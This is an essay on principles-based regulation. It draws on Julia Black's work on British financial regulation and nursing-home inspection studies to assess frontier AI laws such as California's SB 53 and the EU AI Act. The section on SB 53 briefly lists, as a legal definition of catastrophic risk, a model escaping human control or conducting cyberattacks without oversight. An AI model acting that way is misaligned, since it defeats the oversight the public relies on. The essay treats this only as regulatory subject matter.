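# Conditions under which principles-based regulation succeeds or fails

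## What is principles-based regulation, and which AI laws rely on it?

Principles-based regulation sets broad legal duties for firms, such as treating customers fairly, and leaves each firm to work out what those duties mean for its own business. Its usual opposite is regulation by detailed rules, which spell out the required conduct in advance. British finance is the best-known example of the principles-based approach. One regulator, the Securities and Investments Board, issued ten general principles in 1992. Its successor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), based eleven principles of its own on these, and by 2007 it was promoting a "more principles-based" approach to regulation as a whole.

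Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois each enacted comparable laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These laws set a broad task, chiefly managing the risk of catastrophe, and leave most of the method to the developer. Whether that makes them principles-based depends on the meaning of the term, which people have used loosely. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, distinguished four arrangements that all went by that name. She wrote as the financial crisis was turning opinion against the FSA.

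### Rules and principles

A regulator that wants brokers to carry out their customers' orders promptly could use a rule or a principle. In Black's illustration, the rule requires a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. Anyone with the trading records can tell whether the firm broke it. The principle requires the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly, and applying it takes judgment.

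The rule is easy to apply, but a broker can evade it by bundling small orders together until they pass 10,000. It can also produce bad results, since some customers would do better if the broker filled their order gradually over several days. A regulator can fix these faults by adding definitions and exceptions, but the resulting rule is long, takes more information to apply, and still leaves gaps wherever the drafters failed to foresee something. The principle avoids these gaps, but a broker can't tell from its wording how quickly they must fill an order.

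AI law has a similar pair of duties. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework, the published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a highly capable model to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Apart from judging whether a change is material, a regulator can check compliance with the Californian duty by counting days. The European duty doesn't specify how much testing counts as an assessment or how much risk may remain after mitigation, and competent engineers will disagree about both.

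Black lists four features of the FSA's principles: they are general, they use qualitative terms instead of quantities, they are purposive (the text expresses the reason for the duty), and they mostly concern behavior, in words like "integrity" and "reasonable care". Black does not list vagueness to the reader as a feature, and argues that after a certain point, more precision does not bring more certainty. A very detailed rulebook accumulates gaps and inconsistencies, while a general phrase can be perfectly clear to people who already agree about what it requires.

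### Black's four forms

*Formal* principles-based regulation means only that the rulebook contains principles, which can be compatible with almost any behavior by the regulator. Black's example is accounting after the collapse of Enron. Britain's accounting regulators escaped much of the blame by presenting their system as principles-based, yet the British and American provisions that mattered in the case were almost identical, and the difference was in how people applied them.

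*Substantive* principles-based regulation concerns how duties are applied. Black identifies five practices. First, the regulator and firms settle the meaning of a duty through repeated, reasoned exchanges. Second, the regulator negotiates before turning to harsher sanctions, which it uses only if the firm does not respond (responsive enforcement). Third, both sides pay attention to outcomes. Fourth, firms do more of the work of applying the duty to particular cases. Fifth, the regulator examines a firm's internal management systems (meta-regulation). Any of the five can be enough for the label, so the test is loose. A regulator can adopt these practices without principles in its rulebook, as the British Columbia Securities Commission did when its principles-based statute passed but never came into force.

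Black calls a regime *full* when principles and practices coincide. It becomes *polycentric* when other parties also help to work out what the principles mean. For example, every company on the London Stock Exchange's junior market must keep a "nominated adviser", a private firm that guides it on questions such as what counts as "appropriate" corporate governance.

### The case for and against

Regulators like principles because they can apply them to conduct that no specific rule covers. Five Citigroup traders in London built a program that sent simultaneous sell orders for government bonds to several European markets. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market had to close. No rule forbade this, because nobody had imagined it, but in 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and took back £9.96 million in profit for breaching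 two principles, one on care and diligence and one on responsible organization and risk management.

Principles last longer than rules in a market that keeps changing. They also let firms choose how to comply, and they discourage box-ticking, because a firm cannot easily satisfy the letter of "treat customers fairly" while defeating its purpose.

Lawyers most often object that if a regulator can punish conduct that no rule prohibited, firms cannot be sure beforehand what is lawful, and the regulator may in effect be making the law after the event. Consumer advocates have tended to worry instead that a vague duty lets firms do the minimum and call it compliance. The American association of state insurance commissioners blamed the savings and loan crisis on a move to principles-based regulation, and in Britain the 2007 run on the bank Northern Rock damaged confidence in the FSA's approach.

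Black thinks both complaints can be right at the same time and within one regime, even though one predicts nervous firms and the other complacent ones, because a compliance officer and an investor encounter the same principle from different positions. The merits of principles-based regulation depend on how a regulator puts the principles into practice and on the institutions around it.

Rapid change is an especially strong argument for principles-based regulation of AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. It is also hard to decide what such rules should require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) observed that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science. The report,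 which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended that the state build on industry expertise and add ways to independently verify companies' claims, an approach it called "trust but verify". The statutes that followed differ considerably in how much verification they provide for.

### What the AI laws require

| Law | Who must comply | What the developer must publish | What it must follow | Who enforces | When it applies | Black's form |
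|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers: a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and annual revenue above $500 million | Safety framework; report with each new model | Its own framework | Attorney General | January 2026 | Formal |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Same documents | Its own framework | Attorney General | January 2027 | Formal, with the means to become full |
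| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | Same documents, plus audit findings | Its own framework | Attorney General | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Formal, with a polycentric element |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Summaries, where needed, under the Code of Practice | Duties in the Act; the Code, for its signatories | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Full and polycentric in design |

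The state laws share most of their wording. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), those two states and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers deploy the same models everywhere. Federal law could still displace that standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

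SB 53 came first. Its enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

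A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the dangers of the company's internal use of its models. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't need a framework, but they must still publish basic facts about each new model when they release it. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Separate provisions cover incident reports and whistleblowers.

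The law does not require a particular answer on any of the ten topics. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed in its analysis of the bill that it prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law is binding because developers must "comply with" their own frameworks, and a developer that does not is liable to a civil penalty.

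The developer writes the standard that binds it. Suppose one company promises in its framework that, before release, outside specialists will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, while another promises to consult outside specialists "where appropriate". Both have addressed outside assessment. If both then release a model that no outsider has tested, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not. The first company may also change its promise before the release, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

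So the developer also chooses between rules and principles. It can fill its framework with dates, tests and numerical thresholds, which are rules, or with words like "appropriate", which are principles. Developers seem to have an incentive to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and a breach of it is easier to prove. Other factors discourage vagueness. Customers, employees and journalists can read and compare the frameworks, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Many of the promises also predate the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of the law codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow.

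The act's legislative findings include a principle similar to "treat customers fairly". They state that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The section on penalties does not mention this principle.

SB 53 fits Black's scheme awkwardly, but "formal" seems a better description of it than "full". The law is principles-based in form because its framework duty is general and qualitative, though it never specifies the quality of conduct required. In substance, it has two of the five practices: firms work out how to apply the duty, and the law regulates their internal management. Black allows any of the practices to count, so a generous reader could call the regime full. However, there is nobody to carry out continuing conversation and graduated enforcement, the practices that require an active regulator.

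New York's original RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in 2025, prohibited the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* pointed out in comparing the two states' bills. That prohibition was a principle in the full sense, a public standard of conduct that a developer could breach however it had drafted its own documents. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals the earlier article and substitutes one close to California's, with no such prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Unlike California's law, it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a small difference that might matter because it gives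 the state some basis for objecting to an empty framework.

Illinois kept the Californian framework and added a requirement for independent audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviation and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must then publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy.

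An auditor must interpret a loosely worded promise to decide whether a company substantially complied with it. Over several years and several companies, auditors could develop common views about what such phrases require, much as the nominated advisers did in London. This shared interpretation is the polycentric element, although Black reserves the full label for regimes that also have an engaged regulator. California's SB 53 as enacted contains no audit duty, but the state has moved toward outside checking through other legislation. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which set up a state-recognized framework for AI audits and independent verification organizations.

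The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets out providers' duties in the law itself. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Even the duty to report incidents requires interpretation, and Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes legal uncertainty about its scope. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 with contributions from industry, academics and civil society, adds detail to these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties, and those that don't must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

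Signatories also write safety frameworks and set their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, so to that extent a developer in Europe drafts its own standard too. But Article 55 also requires it to mitigate systemic risk, and a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework may still fall short of that duty. In California the same developer would have complied, provided its framework covered the ten topics. The EU regime has the design of full, polycentric regulation in Black's sense, because the statute contains principles, outsiders helped write the code, and developers can discuss the code with a public office.

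### Supervisors and enforcers

A regulator can be a supervisor, an enforcer, or both. A supervisor is a public body in continuing contact with firms, able to question them before anything goes wrong. An enforcer can investigate and seek penalties. The FSA did both jobs. It fined Citigroup, and it also reviewed how firms designed and sold their products, published examples of good and poor practice, and was available to firms that were unsure what fairness required.

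Only California's Attorney General can sue developers for civil penalties under SB 53, though whistleblowers can bring their own actions over retaliation. The act does not provide for routine examination of developers' frameworks. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no power under the act to tell a developer that its thresholds are too high. Neither body can add detail to the law by regulation, beyond a narrow power to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise key definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature.

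The European AI Office is meant to fill both roles. Under the Code, signatories send it their frameworks, and a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market, so that it can raise doubts early. The Commission, which the Office is part of, can impose fines. Under the 2024 text of the Act, providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could fine them only from a year later, which left a year for supervision alone.

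Illinois divides oversight among three parties. Its emergency management agency collects disclosure statements, fees and reports, the Attorney General brings lawsuits, and a private auditor examines each developer every year. The auditor comes closest to having a supervisor's knowledge of the developer, but it is not a public body and can only recommend improvements. The agency could question the contact person each developer must name, but the act gives it no general power to make rules.

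New York has gone furthest among the states toward creating a supervisor. A new office within its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act, and developers will pay proportionate shares of its costs. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement and name people to answer the office's inquiries. The office can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The Attorney General, rather than the office, handles penalties for breaking a framework. The office's rulemaking power could make the regime full in Black's sense, if the office uses it to discuss and clarify what frameworks should contain. A bill that came before the New York State Senate (2026) in May would require the office to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, so developers would no longer be the only ones setting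 the standard.

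## Which conditions do broad principles need, and who says so?

Scholars of financial regulation have tried to list what a principle needs from the institutions around it. In *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (2007), Black and two co-authors from the law firm Herbert Smith, Martyn Hopper and Christa Band, proposed eight preconditions a few months before the run on Northern Rock. In 2008 Black gave a shorter list: regulators and firms must work closely together and trust each other, firms must aim for more than minimal compliance, the regulator must communicate its goals clearly, enforcement must be predictable, and the culture of litigation must be restrained. After the financial crisis, Cristie Ford, a Canadian legal scholar, put more weight on the regulator, which she thought had to be active, capable and skeptical.

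### What the two lists require

Black and colleagues consider continuing dialogue the most important condition. A general term can be clear to people who already agree on its meaning, as lawyers do about "consideration" in contract law. With a principle, firms and regulators have to build that agreement by discussing cases. The firm must work out what the principle means for its own business, and the regulator must then commit to a view on whether that interpretation is acceptable. Both need people with the skill to do this, which the FSA could not assume. It assigned individual supervisors only to firms it ranked as higher priority, and the rest dealt with a call center.

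Firms can tolerate some uncertainty about what a principle means if they can predict how the regulator will treat an honest mistake. They mainly want assurance that the enforcement division won't later punish conduct a supervisor has accepted. Black and colleagues suggest a defense for firms that took all reasonable steps to interpret and apply the principle in good faith. SB 53 has a similar defense for misleading statements, but not for violating a framework.

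Private lawsuits make enforcement less predictable, because each claimant can ask a court to adopt a different reading of the principle. Black thought this problem mattered most for the United States. Under the FSA's regime, customers could not sue a firm merely for breaching a principle. Similarly, under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties over a framework.

The other preconditions limit how the regulator adds detail. It should issue guidance sparingly, because firms tend to treat all guidance as binding and worry that they have missed some. It should also avoid making new law through speeches and enforcement cases, which bypass the public consultation that formal rules require. In the Citigroup case, the FSA interpreted the duty of skill, care and diligence as a duty not to disrupt orderly markets. Black and colleagues suspect that a formal rule imposing that duty would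 have had trouble getting through consultation.

Finally, the regulator must decide where to keep detailed rules. Small firms often prefer them. Rules also help where investors need to compare products, where the conduct is especially dangerous, or where firms have little commercial incentive to behave well. By these criteria, catastrophic AI risk seems to need some detailed rules, since most of the victims would be outside the company. But good rules are hard to write because the science of AI evaluation is immature.

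### Ford's active regulator

*Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) argues that many people were wrong to blame principles-based regulation for the financial crisis. The United States, usually described as rules-based, did no better than Britain. The most alarming problems began with complex products that banks sold privately, outside the normal protections of securities law, and credit-rating agencies faced little regulation of any kind.

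She does think the crisis exposed a danger in leaving details to firms. The usual reason for doing so is that firms know their own business best. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the leading investment banks use their own risk models to set their capital reserves. The banks overvalued hard-to-sell assets, underestimated the risk of rare but very large losses, and kept too little capital. Regulators were supposed to supervise this self-regulation but barely examined the models.

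Ford concludes that regulators need enough staff, reliable information that they can check independently, and skepticism about what firms tell them. She would also consider bright-line rules for matters such as capital, where complexity can defeat a regulator's judgment. And she wants people from outside the industry and its usual circle of experts to take part, because that circle had been prone to groupthink.

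A regulator can also supervise a firm in name only. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, recounts that the FSA was supposed to monitor Northern Rock on a "close and continuous" basis, but that its monitoring was remote and irregular, and the rest of the FSA assumed that far more was going on.

A frontier developer's safety framework resembles an investment bank's risk model, because the company designs its own measure of danger and decides what result is acceptable. By Ford's standard, California's lack of a supervisor is a serious weakness, although publication lets outsiders do some of the checking.

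### Black's seven paradoxes

Black's 2008 paper also describes seven paradoxes, which can appear even where the conditions hold:

- Interpretation: a principle is general on the page, but a regulator may give it a very specific meaning in practice. The rules of London's junior stock market don't say what share of a company's stock the public must be able to buy, but the exchange's rule of thumb is at least 10%.
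- Communication: plain language helps managers to see the purpose of a duty. It can confuse lawyers, whose training teaches them to read legal texts differently from regulators, and a flood of guidance can confuse everyone.
- Compliance: firms are free to choose their own methods, yet they often end up with cautious or nearly identical ones.
- Enforcement: principles need enforcement to be credible, but firms that fear harsh punishment will demand detailed rules instead.
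- Internal management: principles give compliance departments a larger role, which can overload the weak ones.
- Ethics: principles can encourage firms to think about what is right, but they also encourage firms to calculate the risk of being wrong.
- Trust: principles can help to create trust, but they need it in order to work at all.

The paradoxes of internal management and ethics concern what happens inside a firm, where AI laws leave most of the work.

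### Can a safety team say no?

A compliance officer who wants to stop a profitable deal is in a stronger position with a detailed rule, because they can point to it and there is little to discuss. With a principle, they have to argue that the deal would be unfair, and a senior colleague can always argue back. Compliance staff therefore have more work to do under principles and less to rely on. A department that already has expertise and the board's support may gain influence from making these judgments, but the extra work may overwhelm one that has neither.

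Black doubted that most financial firms were ready. She cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 30% of financial institutions said their board's failure to fully accept or understand compliance was a significant hurdle. More than 40% said their systems for managing operational risk, which includes legal and compliance risk, were significantly less developed than those for quantitative risks such as market and credit risk. After the crisis, she described risk and compliance departments as the "Cinderella enclaves" of large financial institutions, relatively underpaid and overlooked in strategic decisions.

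Safety teams at AI developers should have some advantages over these departments. Many of their members are researchers who understand the models well, and some of their work improves the product. However, expertise doesn't give a team the authority to delay a release. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. This is one person's account of one company, and it predates the new laws, but it describes the kind of weakness that worried Black. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal safety group made recommendations and the company's leadership made the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

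SB 53 could strengthen safety teams when a company's framework makes precise promises, because they can point to the law if a release would break one. If the framework only promises to do what is "appropriate", they have to argue about what that means. The wording a developer chooses therefore affects how much power its safety staff will have.

The developers' incentive to be vague has a precedent in British finance. Black and colleagues mention that the FSA penalized Deutsche Bank for breaching rules that did not apply to it, because the bank had adopted an internal policy of following them. They worried that such treatment would deter firms from setting themselves high standards. California has made penalizing firms for breaching their own policies the central mechanism of its law.

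Outsiders can't easily tell which safety teams are strong. The annual audits that Illinois will require may eventually provide better evidence.

### When breaking the law becomes a risk to manage

The ethical paradox arises because a firm can misjudge what a principle requires. Black calls the chance that the regulator will disagree with the firm "interpretive risk". No firm can remove this risk entirely, so somebody has to decide how much to accept. Consultants told financial firms to weigh the cost of compliance against the likely cost of enforcement and damage to their reputation. They warned that a firm with a low appetite for compliance risk could end up with an internal manual longer than the FSA's rulebook.

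Once a firm reasons this way, breaking the law becomes one of its options. Its staff may stop asking whether a course of action is right and start asking whether the firm can get away with it. Risk management can also reduce ethics to a procedure that staff follow without exercising judgment. Compliance staff often say that they only advise and that the business "owns" the risk, which may leave nobody feeling responsible for the ethical decision. These are problems because principles-based regulation relies on firms that want to do more than the minimum.

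Black presents this as a possibility. Her evidence comes largely from writing about law firms and Enron's auditors, and she accepts that the same tension exists under detailed rules. She thinks principles may make it worse, because they require more judgment and leave more uncertainty about enforcement, but says this is still unclear.

Applying the argument to AI requires care, because safety frameworks are themselves risk management documents. A team that estimates whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is managing risk to the public, which is what the law is meant to achieve. The paradox concerns risk to the company, and would arise if staff began to ask mainly whether a release would count as a breach and what the breach would cost.

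Under SB 53, a developer can also change its promise instead of breaking it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would acknowledge the change publicly. There is a reasonable case for such a clause, since one company's restraint may achieve little if its rivals show none. But the clause also allows competition to lower the standard without anyone breaking the law.

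The motives of safety staff are a reason for some optimism. Many chose the work because they worried about catastrophes, and a change in the law is unlikely to make them care only about fines. The more serious danger is probably the division of responsibility that Black describes, in which the safety team reports the risk and executives under commercial pressure decide whether to accept it.

### Should the label be retired?

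Lawrence Cunningham, an American law professor, thinks nobody should describe a regulatory system as "principles-based". In *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law* (2007), he accepts that a single provision can be more like a rule or more like a principle, but a whole system contains many provisions of both kinds, and they affect one another. The duties that company directors owe to shareholders, for example, look like principles, but courts have applied them so often that they have acquired a rule-like structure. Counting the principles in a statute book is therefore a poor guide to how the system works.

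Cunningham considers three explanations for the popularity of the "principles-based" label. Regulators may like principles because they widen the scope for enforcement and make firms cautious, and reformers may be using the word to call for better ethics. But he finds the political explanation most convincing, that jurisdictions use the label to compete. British Columbia advertised principles to challenge Ontario's dominance of Canadian securities regulation, and promoters of international accounting standards used principles to compete against American standards. He calls this a form of misleading advertising.

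Black agreed with much of this. In 2008 she replied that the presence of principles in a rulebook reveals little about a regime, which is why she separated formal from substantive principles-based regulation. By 2010 she had conceded that calling a regime rules-based or principles-based "does not take us very far", and that it was better to ask what role each type of provision should play. She still thought the term "principles-based" useful for a set of regulatory practices, such as negotiating the meaning of a duty.

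Cunningham's objection weakens the case for the label "principles-based" more than the case for the list of conditions. SB 53 combines a 30-day deadline with a general duty to describe how a developer handles catastrophic risk, and calling the whole statute "principles-based" hides the difference. But somebody still has to interpret the general duty, whatever the statute is called. It makes sense to apply the conditions to each broad duty separately.

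### How good is the evidence?

The 2007 list began as the informed judgment of practitioners. Black's *Principles based regulation* (2007), which she presented in Sydney, explains that an earlier draft with her co-authors was the basis for two roundtables with industry and regulators that February and March. Herbert Smith co-hosted and funded them. The participants knew how the FSA worked in practice, but they also had their own interests, and regulated firms would naturally want a few of the conditions, such as a good-faith defense and restraint in issuing guidance. Black said in Sydney that researchers still needed to examine whether principles changed behavior as people claimed, and what institutions principles needed around them.

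Most of the other support comes from case studies. Ford describes one that compared two ways of supervising brokers in British Columbia. Existing rules required daily and monthly reviews of transactions, while a proposed principle required only an "effective system" for compliance. The four firms in the study said the mandatory reviews were burdensome and missed abuses that showed up as patterns of behavior. Each firm had already built its own parallel system. The study concluded that the principle would protect investors better and cost less. British Columbia's new statute never took effect, so nobody could check the prediction.

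Black called the financial crisis a global experiment in regulatory techniques, all of which failed at least once. It was a poor experiment for testing individual conditions, because countries differed in their rules, supervisors, politics and banks all at once. The evidence suggests how principles might fail, but it can't show how much each condition matters or whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

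Many of the conditions apply to detailed rules as well. Black and colleagues say that any regime depends on conversations about what its requirements mean. Firms need competent compliance departments under either approach, and Black notes that the form of the rules never appears as a factor in studies of internal compliance. Regulators with detailed rulebooks can also be reluctant to enforce them, as critics said of Canada's securities regulators. If California lacks the staff to investigate a developer, more precise duties would make a breach easier to recognize, but the state would still need people to look for it.

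Principles depend more on trust and goodwill than specific rules do. A supervisor can tell an uncooperative firm to install a fire door of a certain size, but will struggle to negotiate the meaning of "a safe system of work" with a firm that rejects the supervisor's authority to interpret it. Black, following the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, therefore recommends bright-line rules for firms that neither know what they should do nor want to do it. Frontier developers know more about their models than any regulator does, so the case for giving them principles depends heavily on whether they are willing to comply.

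## How do regulators and firms come to agree on what a principle means?

A firm that is willing to comply with a principle still has to read it as the regulator does. Black uses the term "interpretive community" for a group whose members read a text the same way because they share training and practice. The idea comes from Stanley Fish, an American literary theorist.

### From poems to rulebooks

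Fish wanted to explain why readers often agree about a poem whose words allow many readings. *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980) describes an experiment he improvised in 1971. He left a list of linguists' surnames on the blackboard after one class, drew a frame around it, and told the next class, which was studying religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students interpreted it easily, connecting "Jacobs" with Jacob's ladder and "Rosenbaum", German for rose tree, with the Virgin Mary. Fish concluded that their training had taught them what to look for, and that readers agree when they have learned the same habits of reading.

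Black applied this idea to British financial regulation in *Rules and Regulators* (1997). On her account, a rule is certain if the firm, the regulator and any tribunal that may hear a case understand it the same way. A regulator can therefore make a broad duty more certain by teaching people to read it the same way, without changing its wording.

If a community settles what a text means, as this theory holds, the wording alone can't stop it from settling on a bad reading. Firms and supervisors who talk only to each other might come to accept a weak practice as "fair", while a customer who understood the word in its ordinary sense would have no say. Their agreement would make the principle predictable, but it may still fail to protect anyone.

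### How a conversation produces agreement

Suppose a broker with a duty to treat customers fairly has to decide how quickly to fill a very large sell order. It spreads the order over three days, because selling everything at once would depress the price, and records its reasons. Its supervisor asks whether the customer knew about the delay, and accepts the practice as long as the broker tells customers in advance. When a second broker proposes to take two weeks, the supervisor can compare the cases and explain why that is too long. If the broker disagrees, then in Black's account the two sides try to settle the matter by asking what the duty is for. Lawyers, consultants and trade associations pass the answers on to other firms. After enough cases, firms and supervisors can predict how a new one will be decided.

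A shared understanding that forms through frequent contact depends on who belongs to the group. On London's junior stock market, companies, advisers and the exchange talked so often that they called themselves a community, and they left many of their shared standards unwritten. Newcomers did not know these standards. In 2007 the exchange restated its rules, partly to make some of the unwritten standards explicit.

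A regulator's staff can also agree on what a principle means and fail to tell anyone else, which is the danger in Black's interpretive paradox. Supervisors may adopt a specific reading of a general duty to avoid rethinking every case, or because their managers made a policy decision and never put it in the rules. Firms that see only the general words will think they have more freedom than they do. Several communities within one regime can each be confident of a different reading.

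### Why managers and lawyers read differently

Managers often like principles that their lawyers and compliance staff dislike. Black's communicative paradox helps to explain why. Legal language gives many ordinary words restricted meanings, and lawyers learn to interpret it by conventions that courts have developed over centuries. Regulators are more inclined to ask what a duty is for and what would follow from each reading. They may not feel bound by their earlier decisions, and they may bring a case partly to send a message to the rest of the industry. Lawyers can usually estimate how a court would interpret a contract, but those skills are less useful for predicting what a regulator will decide.

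A manager without legal training may find "treat customers fairly" perfectly clear. The manager could be wrong, since a manager and a supervisor can each find a duty obvious yet understand it differently. Black also suspects that lawyers object to principles partly for political reasons. She thinks they might be less hostile to principles if courts applied them, although regulators and senior managers would then object.

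### The nursing-home studies

The best evidence on whether people can apply vague standards consistently comes from nursing homes. In 1987, after a series of scandals, Australia introduced 31 broad standards negotiated among federal and state governments, the industry, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a "homelike environment". Critics dismissed them as "motherhood statements". The United States had over 500 federal standards by 1986, most of them far more specific, and state rules brought the total to around a thousand in most states.

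*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared the American and Australian systems. John and Valerie Braithwaite, of the Australian National University, had at first agreed with the critics. They told American regulators that Australia's standards were only a start and still needed detailed guidelines.

To test the Australian standards, their team recruited 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. A government team of two or three inspectors made its normal visit to each home while an experienced nurse inspected it independently. The nurse and the inspectors could not discuss the standards during the visit. Each side then rated the home on all 31 standards as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The researchers compared the ratings before the two sides had spoken, after they had exchanged information, and after the home had responded.

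The two sides agreed closely from the start. The reliability coefficient for a home's total score, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.93 before they conferred and 0.96 afterwards. Even on the homelike environment, their independent ratings matched in 88% of homes, rising to 94% after they conferred. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) also reports kappa, which discounts the matches expected by chance. It was 0.77 to 0.89 for the homelike environment and 0.83 to 0.87 for the correct use of physical restraints.

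The researchers also asked 410 directors of nursing to rate their own nursing homes soon after an inspection, and on average the directors matched the inspectors on 92% of ratings. The recent inspection may have influenced them, but 93% of the country's directors had also taken a course on the standards. Inspectors and managers had therefore learned to read the standards together, much as Fish's students had learned to read poems.

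American studies found much less agreement:

| Study | Homes | Time between the two inspections | Agreement on violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1982 | 20 | About 30 days | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
| New York and Massachusetts, 1985 | 13 | None | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 1987 | 21 | One day | The second team cited 25% of the regulations that the first team had cited |

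These percentages are not directly comparable with the Australian ones, because the American figures count only violations, while the Australian figures also count agreement that a home had met a standard. Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that their inspectors agreed about failures as readily as about passes, and that most homes failed 12 of the 31 standards. Timing probably also matters. The American study in which both teams visited together, as they did in Australia, found far more agreement than the others. But homes usually fix problems after a first inspection, so the second team should find fewer violations. In Wisconsin and Tennessee it found more, so changes in the homes can't explain most of the disagreement.

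### Why the broad standards were more consistent

The researchers watched more than 100 inspections in the two countries and concluded that the number of American rules made inspections less consistent. Nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind, so inspectors formed a general impression that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. Depending on how hard they looked, they might find three, one or none. They marked the remaining rules as met, often without considering them. One team found food problems so serious that they needed a specialist, so it passed the home on every dietary rule. The specialist came two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same rules.

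More rules gave inspectors more discretion because they could choose which to use. An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards one by one, list the evidence for and against each, and go back for more information if it had too little. It then had to explain every rating to the nursing home's managers, whereas an American team reported only the violations.

Detailed instructions for inspectors caused similar trouble. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Until 1990, American inspectors had to choose their sample of residents at random. Some quietly added a neglected resident they had met on the way in, while others followed the procedure and ignored the neglect. The researchers watched four nurses spend 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for sampling.

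Australian inspectors could follow whatever evidence they found, and they judged results from the residents' point of view. Two inspectors who may never agree on what good food is can still agree on whether the residents of a home like their meals. Residents also gave meaning to words such as "privacy". In Chicago, a rule prohibited a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. An inspector found two residents in breach of the rule, but neither could use the toilet and moving would have upset them both. He ignored the violation but warned that another inspector might cite it. Under the Australian standards, he would only have had to ask what was best for the residents.

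Australia combined vaguely worded standards with a shared course, an obligation to discuss each standard, and residents whose experience could settle disagreements. The findings therefore don't show that vague wording produces consistency on its own.

### How far to trust the result

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge that their hypothesis may be wrong, because all the studies were small and flawed. In their own work, they compared inspectors only within the same state, and their fieldwork suggested serious inconsistency between states. The American result may also be partly due to the number of rules, since an inspector who can choose among 500 has more ways to differ from a colleague. The researchers accept this but see it as a fault of having so many rules.

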